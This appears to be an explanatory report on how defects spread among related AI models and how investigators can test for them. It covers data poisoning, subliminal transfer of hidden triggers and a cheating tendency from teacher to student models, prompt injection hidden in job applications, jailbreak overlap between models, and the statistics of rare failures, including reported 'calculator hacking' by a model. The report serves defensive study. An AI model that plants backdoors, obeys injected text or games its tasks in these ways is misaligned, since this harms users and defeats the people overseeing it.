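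CLIP, a network that links pictures with words, was trained on few examples of many rare things. According to Chen and colleagues, chatbots and image generators that rely on CLIP also fail to recognise or draw those things. Chen and colleagues also report that labelling errors in training data consistently made models worse on unfamiliar kinds of input, and on familiar kinds too once more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

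An attacker can also *poison* the data by planting examples that teach a model something harmful. In one experiment that Ghanem describes, a handful of crafted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, and the attacker could target a particular software project.

Models descended from those trained on faulty data may also have the defect. A developer can prevent it by removing the bad examples before training, but Chen and colleagues argue that the largest datasets are too big and opaque to clean completely. After training, the developer can retrain from scratch or correct the behaviour through fine-tuning, though Chen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may only hide the damage. To find out which models were trained on a source, outsiders could plant harmless examples, which Ghanem calls canaries, in public data and later look for them in the models' behaviour.

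Cleaning the data also assumes that someone can recognise a bad example. Later experiments with teacher and student models found that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data in which neither a person nor a filter would notice anything wrong.

### What a student picks up from its teacher

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note that this worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model but failed when, for example, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

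*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation of how a trait can pass from one model to another. If two models start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training one on the other's outputs moves its weights toward the other's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

Dubiński and colleagues passed a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat between copies of one base model. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on other prompts. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.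 In both cases the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. The French trigger also transferred through text alone, but it took 50 times as much data and was weaker.

Some researchers have found no transfer between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a Nemotron student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student learned nothing from those answers, though it learned the task easily when taught directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

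Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer between different models, but it was usually weak. They ran thousands of small experiments and counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same version of the small model Pythia, 97% of runs succeeded, and in the typical successful run the probability of naming the animal rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of runs succeeded, with a typical rise of 0.8 points in those runs. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

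Subliminal learning therefore doesn't strictly require a common base, but in most experiments the effect is much stronger with one. The main exception is training on the teacher's probabilities, where Tang, Anand and Paulo found no consistent advantage for students with the same base. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer may be more ordinary copying, because the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names. In one test with a smaller Pythia model as teacher and a larger one as student, almost nothing passed once they removed those names from the calculation.

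Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on one training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison using a learning rate (the size of each training step) suited to each rank. The peak disappeared, and transfer was strongest with the smallest add-ons. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

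Full fine-tuning can also transmit a trait, but Feng and colleagues found that it needs orders of magnitude more data than LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed transmission under full fine-tuning in a small model, so the claim that LoRA causes the effect looks wrong. These results weaken the hope that light fine-tuning would limit what a student model picks up, which matters because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA.

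Ordinary prose can carry opinions further between models than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing a liking for Catholicism, New York City and Ronald Reagan, among other opinions, between model families through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found people and AI judges can often spot traces of the opinion in such text, which would make the transfer a case of imperfect filtering.

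A faulty teacher can pass its defect to its students and their descendants, especially students that share its base model. Using a student with a different base model blocks most of the transfer through numbers, but deleting explicit mentions of the trait does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify inherited traits from the changes in a student's weights, so investigators who have the weights may be able to check for them without the training data.

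### Filters, instructions and tools

A filter, a set of standing instructions or a document reader may be faulty because it lacks a rule, has a wrong setting or draws on information that an attacker can alter. Ghanem lists prompt injection, the attack shown in the hidden-sentence example, among the weaknesses that recur wherever systems share this kind of software.

Every product that uses the faulty version of a component has the defect, whichever model it runs, but the defect doesn't always cause a failure. For example, if a filter misses dangerous requests in Welsh, the product fails only when the model behind the filter would answer them. Correcting a component often costs much less than retraining a model. One correction reaches every customer at once if the supplier runs the component as an online service, but companies that have installed their own copies must each update them, and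 some won't.

Many filters are themselves AI models, so they can have a less obvious connection to the models they check. Ghanem argues that if both models come from the same base or learned from the same data, they tend to have the same blind spots, even if separate companies run them. Such a filter would be worst at catching the errors the other model is most likely to make. The broadest form of Ghanem's claim covers AI that writes, defends and attacks software, and Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has fully tested.

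### Tracing a defect to a component

Suppose the hidden sentence works on the hiring tool. The investigators first need to measure how often it works under fixed conditions, because otherwise they can't tell whether a later change fixed the problem. If the sentence works in 30% of trials, ten failures in a row after a change are unlikely to be luck, since they would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If it works in only 5% of trials, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about 60% of the time.

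Investigators can then try the same document on the bare model, without the hiring tool's instructions, filter or document reader. If the trick still works, the cause is probably in the weights, the tokenizer or the training behind them. If the hiring company had fine-tuned its copy, they should repeat the trial on the original base model to see whether it has the fault too.

A clean result on the bare model is harder to interpret, because a defect in the weights may appear only under particular instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a subliminal preference for wolves into a Qwen model while its usual standing instructions were in place. With those instructions, the model named the wolf in about 50% of its answers. Without them, it did so in 13%, close to the 9% of a model without the training. Investigators who tested only the bare model might have blamed the instructions for the preference,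 although training had put it in the weights.

The investigators should therefore go back to the full hiring tool and swap one component at a time, keeping everything else the same. If a different document reader stops the failures, the original reader is the most likely cause. They should also put the original reader into a system where the trick doesn't work. If that system starts to fail, the evidence against the reader is much stronger.

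Nief and colleagues ran a similar test inside a model. When they activated the LoRA add-on only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in its instructions, most of the preference came back. When they activated it everywhere except there, the preference largely disappeared. They caution that parts of a network can interfere with each other. Parts of a whole system can too. A reader that passes on hidden text and a filter that ignores it may cause a failure only in combination, in which case replacing either one would stop it.

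Finally, the investigators should test a relative that shares only the suspect part. If they suspect the document reader, they could test another company's product that uses the same reader with a different model, filter and instructions. If they suspect the base model, they need a system that runs on it but shares nothing else with the hiring tool. They may have to assemble one, because products built on the same model often share other things too.

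### How much one relative can reveal

Suppose the investigators have found the defect in the hiring tool. They think it is equally likely to be *shared*, meaning it comes from the component they suspect, or *local* to the hiring tool. They test one relative that has the same component. If the defect is shared, the relative shows it with probability 0.8. The probability is below 1 because the test might not trigger the defect, or another part of the relative might suppress it. If the defect is local, the relative has a 0.05 chance of failing in the same way from a separate cause.

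Out of 1,000 such investigations, the defect would be shared in 500, and the relative would show it in 400 of those. It would be local in the other 500, and the relative would show it in 25. If the test is positive, the probability that the defect is shared is therefore:

400 / (400 + 25) ≈ 0.94

If the test is negative, it is:

100 / (100 + 475) ≈ 0.17

The positive result is more informative because it multiplies the odds of a shared defect by 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05), while the negative result divides them by only 4.75 (0.95 divided by 0.2). If one relative tested positive and another negative, the probability of a shared defect would be about 0.77, provided that the relatives have nothing else in common that affects both results.

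These figures depend on which relative is tested. Suppose the investigators suspect the base model, but the relative also uses the hiring tool's document reader. A fault in the reader would then produce the same failure in both products. If that raises the chance of a misleading positive from 0.05 to 0.4, a positive result raises the probability that the base model is at fault only to 0.67. A relative with a strong filter may instead hide a shared defect. If its chance of showing the defect is 0.4 rather than 0.8, a negative result lowers the probability that the base model is at fault only to 0.39.

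The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If the trick had already worked on the bare model, the investigators might start at 0.9 instead of 0.5. One negative test on a relative would then lower their estimate to 0.65, and they should still think the defect is more likely than not to be shared.

The 0.94 is the probability that the suspect component is the cause, not the share of other systems that would fail. After one positive result, the chance that the next comparable system in the family shows the defect is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.05, or about 0.76.

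## How often related models fail on the same inputs

That calculation assumed that a relative has a 0.8 chance of failing if it shares the defect and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't. The real figures depend on the kind of failure and on what the two models have in common. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in failures for *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model answer a request it normally refuses. It tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same prompts.

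### An experiment with 150 models

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models. It covers 25 *data recipes*, each a way of choosing, filtering and mixing training text. Each recipe has three models with 1 billion parameters (weights), pretrained in separate runs on the same text with the same settings. The runs differ only in their *seed*, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training text.

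Chang and colleagues put each of these 75 base models through the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Any two share a pretraining run, only a data recipe, or neither. Even pairs that share neither have the same architecture and safety training, so they are more alike than rival companies' products usually are.

Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test collections. It answered each prompt 20 times, because a model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Another AI model, WildGuard, judged which answers were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two lists of failure rates. The correlation is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt,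 and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a model fails on a prompt half the time, one set of 20 answers might contain eight failures and the next set twelve, so even a model compared with itself would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves and correlated them. If the halves correlate at h, two full sets of answers should correlate at about 2h/(1 + h), which is the model's *reliability*, ρ. They then divided the observed correlation r between models a and b by the reliabilities:

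corrected r = r / √(ρₐ ρ_b)

In one group of twelve models, pairs from the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930, and the reliabilities were around 0.945. The corrected correlation is 0.930/0.945, or about 0.984.

### What a shared pretraining run adds

The table gives the main results. A "reliable failure" is a prompt on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. The last column concerns attack templates, which are wordings that an attacker can wrap around many requests. It shows how often the order of two templates was reversed on the second model when one had beaten the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first.

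| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation | Reliable failures that carry over | Template order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, compared with 0.032 for sharing a data recipe. The advantage of a shared run ranged from 0.145 to 0.209 across all 25 recipes. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on its closest relative in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from another run of the same recipe.

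Shared training text can give models some of the same defects, but it was a poor reason to expect a jailbreak that worked on one of these models to work on another.

The 75.0% looks low for two models that correlate at 0.984, partly because the threshold is strict. A prompt with a true failure rate of exactly 90% would reach 18 failures out of 20 only about 68% of the time, so some reliable failures would miss the threshold even if the researchers tested the same model again. A less strict measure takes the tenth of the prompts on which one model fails most and compares how often another model fails on them. A model from the same run failed 99.4% as often as the first, a model from another run of the same recipe 93.1% as often, and a model that shared neither the run nor the recipe 91.9% as often. The strongest jailbreaks therefore worked fairly well on all the models, even though many individual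 prompts worked less often on some models than on others.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Repeating a model's training with the same seed may not reproduce its weaknesses or strengths, because the weights can end up very different. Chang and colleagues retrained one of the base models twice with the same seed, data order and starting weights, and the repeats diverged almost at once. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In short trial runs, the weights differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of the first full repeat, its weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

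After post-training, models from the original run and its two same-seed repeats correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, models from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and models from a single run at 0.985. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order with another run did not detectably raise the correlation. These comparisons rest on a handful of base models, so they could miss a small effect.

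For jailbreaks, then, a test result describes a particular set of trained weights, not the procedure that produced them. This supports defining a family by descent when the suspected defect is in the weights. A developer who retrains a model from scratch also can't rely on the old model's results for specific prompts, however carefully they repeat the process.

The pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and correctly matched all 75 of the other models to these references by correlation alone. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time, compared with one time in 75 by guessing. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases even with nearly all the prompts.

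Like the tests of descent that need only a product's answers, this one could show which of a developer's models a product runs on. But Chang and colleagues tried it only on models that had the same post-training in a different order, so 50 prompts may not be enough for a commercial chatbot.

### Which prompts work, and how often

The correlations reflect which prompts cause failures, not how often a model fails overall. If one model failed half as often as another on every prompt, their failure rates would still correlate perfectly.

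The data recipe mattered much more for the average failure rate, accounting for 49% of the variation between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for the remaining 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

So two models trained on the same text can be about equally easy to jailbreak but vulnerable to different jailbreaks. An investigator can use one model's failure rate to estimate a retrained version's rate, but even that estimate is rough. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as recipes typically differed from each other.

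### How far the experiment reaches

The largest of these models has 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Chang and colleagues found a similar advantage for a shared run in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but that range is too narrow to show what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Testing models that large would be expensive because it requires several complete pretraining runs of the same recipe.

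All the models also come from one collection and went through the same post-training procedure. However, when the researchers replaced the safety data for one recipe, the advantage of a shared run barely changed (0.178 compared with 0.175).

The judge, WildGuard, is a more awkward problem because it often labelled refusals as failures. When two of the researchers labelled 383 answers by hand, they counted about 30% as failures, while WildGuard counted 55%. Correcting for this lowers the models' average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The errors could also inflate the correlations, because two models from the same run write nearly identical answers, and WildGuard may mislabel both in the same way.

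To check, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. With their labels, pairs of models from the same run still correlated more closely than pairs from different runs. The difference was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) before correction for noise, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203.

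The 0.984 is the most comparable figure for the 40 systems in the example, which all run on one base model. But it is close to a best case, because the paired models had no separate fine-tuning, no standing instructions of their own and no filters. Chang and colleagues also didn't test sentences hidden in documents, and weakness to those may follow a different pattern.

### Families of commercial models

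Studies of larger models can't separate the effects of a shared pretraining run from those of everything else a developer reuses, but they do show how similar models within a product line are. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared how twelve models responded to several styles of persuasion across ten categories of harm. The two GPT models had very similar failure profiles, with correlations of around 0.9 for most combinations, and so did the three Gemini models. Two sizes of Llama 2 resembled each other, but a Llama 3 model was more vulnerable and had a different profile.

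Nihal and colleagues attribute the similarities to shared architecture and training methods. That is plausible, but two GPT models are a small sample, and the researchers couldn't inspect how OpenAI or Google had trained their models. The Llama result suggests that a shared brand is not enough reason to treat models from different generations as one family.

These profiles are also averages over categories of 30 requests each. Two models could both fail on 18 of the 30 and share only six of those failures. Investigators can learn from a similar profile which kinds of attack to try on a related model, but not which individual attacks will work.

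*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing failures on single requests. It measures how often at least one model in a group complies with a harmful request. The group would fail exactly as often as its weakest member if all the models failed on the same requests, and much more often if their failures were independent. The figures below for independent failures are calculated from the individual failure rates that the paper reports for one attack method on models that process both images and text.

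| Group | Weakest member fails | Group would fail if failures were independent | Group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLaVA models of the same version | 34.3% | 45.3% | 38.9% |
| Four LLaVA models of several versions | 75.2% | 95.1% | 87.6% |
| Four models from different families | 77.7% | 97.6% | 89.1% |

All three groups lie between the two extremes. In the first, the stronger model failed on 16.7% of requests, and the weaker model handled more than a quarter of those safely. So even if the weakest model in a family passes a test, the others may still fail it. The failures of the four LLaVA models also overlapped no more than those of the four models from different families. The attack adapted each request to its target, so the models didn't receive identical inputs, and some of the differences may come from the attack adapting successfully to one model but not to another.

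### Unrelated models share errors too

Even unrelated models' failures are surprisingly highly correlated on ordinary questions with right and wrong answers. A high correlation within a family therefore means little until investigators compare it with the correlation between unrelated models.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an early large study, analysed three years of results from commercial services that recognise speech, facial expressions or the mood of a text, with three competing services for each task. On one set of speech recordings, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than independent errors would produce in all eleven datasets.

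Improvements rarely fixed these shared failures. When Amazon's service improved on one set of reviews, it corrected 303 errors, none of them on reviews that both rivals had also misclassified. Across all the improvements the team studied, errors that every competitor also made were 27% of those that could have been corrected, but only about 10% of those that were.

Some inputs may be harder than others, and that alone would make the failures overlap. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. They also couldn't trace the overlap to a shared component. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team knew nothing about the training data or models behind the commercial products.

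In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in language models. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they came from different companies.

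Two of the 71 models, one sold by Google and the other by the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Agreement that close is a good reason to ask both companies what their models have in common.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. This suggests that hiring tools from different suppliers may turn away the same applicants, though not all of the difference is error, since firms that judged applicants perfectly would also reject many of the same people.

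In newer work, errors remain highly correlated between models from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when several models missed a legal question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

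### Does belonging to a family add anything?

Two studies appear to disagree about whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about pictures and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. An algorithm that saw only the models' errors could partly reconstruct the families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unfamiliar quantities, found no distinguishable difference in error correlation between same-family pairs and other pairs. In that study, errors in single answers from different models correlated at 0.59, and errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91.

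In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the pair of different models with the most similar errors was a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

The studies probably disagree in part because "family" can mean different degrees of relatedness. The largest family in Bugaud's study included several fine-tuned variants of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas the two Qwen models in the fact-checking study differed in size and may have had little in common beyond their developer and some training text. If the jailbreak results apply here, variants of one trained network should resemble each other closely, while separately pretrained models from one developer should be only slightly more alike than unrelated models.

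Question difficulty can also hide similarities between related models. Almost any two models will do badly on a very hard question, so a comparison of raw scores partly measures how hard the questions are. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compares 24 models after adjusting for each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Among the 276 possible pairs, a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models had the most similar remaining errors.

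The wording of two models' answers may help investigators who don't know how the models are related. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, as a computer compresses a file. Two models share patterns of wording if their answers take up less space when compressed together than separately. The researchers also compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. But the relationship was weak for individual pairs, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. The method could help an investigator choose varied models to test, but it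 couldn't show that two models share a defect.

### How a high correlation can hide differences

Suppose investigators try 1,000 inputs on two models. Both models always fail on 450 of them and never fail on another 450. On the remaining 100, one model always fails and the other never does, and each model is the one that fails on 50 of them. The correlation between the models' failures is 0.8, close to the figure for two training runs that use the same data recipe, but the models behave in opposite ways on a tenth of the inputs. If only one of the 1,000 inputs triggers a dangerous defect, the correlation changes by about 0.002 depending on whether the models agree on that input.

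Much of the correlation comes from inputs on which nearly every model behaves alike. Whatever their ancestry, models tend to refuse the most blatant harmful requests and comply under the strongest attack templates. Chang and colleagues measured this on 1,212 of their prompts, which combined 300 requests with 91 templates. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both to leave the effect of each particular combination. The gap between model pairs from the same run and model pairs from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from different runs had been alike mostly in which templates and requests were strong against them in general, and much less in which combinations worked.

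To decide whether the hidden sentence will work on the meeting summariser, investigators should therefore look at how often sentences that work on the hiring tool also work on other systems with the same base model, rather than at a single overall correlation. They can estimate this rate by trying a few dozen such sentences on several relatives. Ideally, some of these sentences would only just succeed on the hiring tool, because the strongest ones will probably work almost anywhere.

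Testers should also try the same hidden sentences on a few systems with a different base model. In the earlier calculation, an unrelated cause had only a 5% chance of producing the same failure. For jailbreaks that would be far too low, since 58.7% of reliable failures carried over even between models with different pretraining runs and different data. If the sentences work just as often on systems with a different base model, their success on the related systems is little evidence that the shared weights are the cause. The cause may be something all the systems have in common, or a weakness that most current models have.

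## What a test without failures shows about one system

If investigators give the hiring tool 3,000 documents containing hidden sentences and it follows its operator's instructions every time, the result puts an upper limit on how often the tool fails.

### The limit from zero failures

Let p be the probability that the tool fails in one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

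(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%. If employers run a million applications a day through the tool, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The investigators would need three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

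The 0.1% is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the true rate could be zero. It means that if the rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability would depend on what the investigators had reason to believe before the test.

If neither of two models fails a test, the test can't show which is safer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 trials each, the original and fine-tuned models typically both had no failures. It took a few hundred thousand trials to confirm that the fine-tuning had helped. Reichherzer and colleagues also cite a study that found no cases of one kind of cheating in 2,800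 trials of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the rate of that cheating could still be as high as about 0.11%.

### Three premises and how they break

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the inputs resemble those in real use, and the judge (a person or program that labels each answer) recognises every failure.

Trials are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help to predict the result of another. Trials often aren't independent, because investigators write a few hundred documents and make slight variants of each. If they write 300 documents with ten variants each, and the variants of a document always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials contain only 300 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 1%.

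The limit also applies only to the mix of inputs that the trials came from. Before release, developers mostly test models on prompts that someone wrote or selected to be difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more representative method at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's failure rate.

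Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a kind of cheating they call "calculator hacking", and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. At the forecast rate, a test of 100,000 conversations would have an 18% chance of finding no cases. If it found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the true rate.

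A sample of real conversations can also leave out the relevant cases. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments and traffic from companies that build products on OpenAI's models, so their sample would be little help in testing how a model responds to sentences hidden in job applications. No sample of ordinary use represents an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

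The effect of an imperfect judge is easier to calculate. If the judge detects a share s of the failures, the measured failure rate is s × p, and the limit becomes 3/(s × n). A judge that misses half of the failures therefore doubles the limit. Labelling refusals as failures, as WildGuard often did in the jailbreak experiment, causes false alarms but doesn't hide real failures.

### How sensitive a test is

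The same quantities determine a test's sensitivity, or its chance of revealing a defect that is there. If a defect makes the system fail in a share p of trials, then:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s × p)ⁿ

Suppose the judge recognises 80% of failures and the investigators run 3,000 trials. The test then has a 91% chance of detecting a defect that causes a failure in one trial in 1,000, but only a 21% chance of detecting one that causes a failure in one trial in 10,000. If the investigators initially gave the defect a 50% probability, a test with no detected failures would lower that to 8% for the more frequent failure rate, but only to 44% for the rarer one.

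A test's sensitivity therefore depends on the defect. If the hidden sentence works only in Portuguese and all 3,000 documents are in English, the sensitivity is zero, and more English documents won't raise it.

### One input many times, or many inputs once

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a system has some probability of failing on each input. Its overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities across all inputs.

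Two hiring tools can both fail in 0.1% of uses but in different ways. Suppose the first always fails on one document in 1,000 and never on the others, while the second has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any document. Testing either tool once on each of 3,000 different documents has a 95% chance of producing a failure. Testing a single document 3,000 times has the same chance with the second tool, but only a 0.1% chance with the first, because the investigators would have to pick one of the bad documents. Repeated tests of one input without a failure therefore put an upper limit on the failure rate for that input only.

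Testing each input only once has a different weakness, because it doesn't show what happens when someone asks again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at random. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

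| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many answers per request, even a very accurate judge can inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful answer even if none had. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, but some of the increase could still come from the judge's errors.

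The wording of a request also matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. Many of the rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but an almost one-in-five chance with a rewrite that had the same meaning.

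To estimate the overall failure rate, investigators should therefore usually test different inputs. Repeating the same input is more useful for studying what happens when people can try again, and for finding inputs on which the system nearly fails.

### Forecasting from near misses

A count of zero failures doesn't show how close each input came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to forecast the worst result among many more queries than it tests.

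They begin with each query's *elicitation probability*, p, which is the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers. If they are interested in one exact answer, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's probabilities for each token. Jones and colleagues then convert p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one in two.

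The next step is to rank the queries. Among 1,000 queries, about 1/1,000 score at least as high as the top one, and 1/100 score at least as high as the tenth. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score ψ or more, Jones and colleagues assume that its logarithm follows a straight line at the high end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Since roughly one query in n should reach the highest score among n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

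ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Reversing the conversion, with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), gives the forecast probability.

Suppose the fitted line puts the top 1/100 of queries at a probability of one in a million and the top 1/1,000 at one in 10,000. The score rises by about 0.41 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. At 100,000 queries it would reach about −1.41, or a probability of 1.7%. So the worst of 100,000 queries would be expected to produce the behaviour about once in 60 answers, even if the worst query in the test would produce it only once in 10,000.

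The straight line has some support in extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples approach one of three standard forms, and the line fits one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose that form partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main argument for the method is how well it works.

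### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used two Claude models and the corresponding base models, and mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

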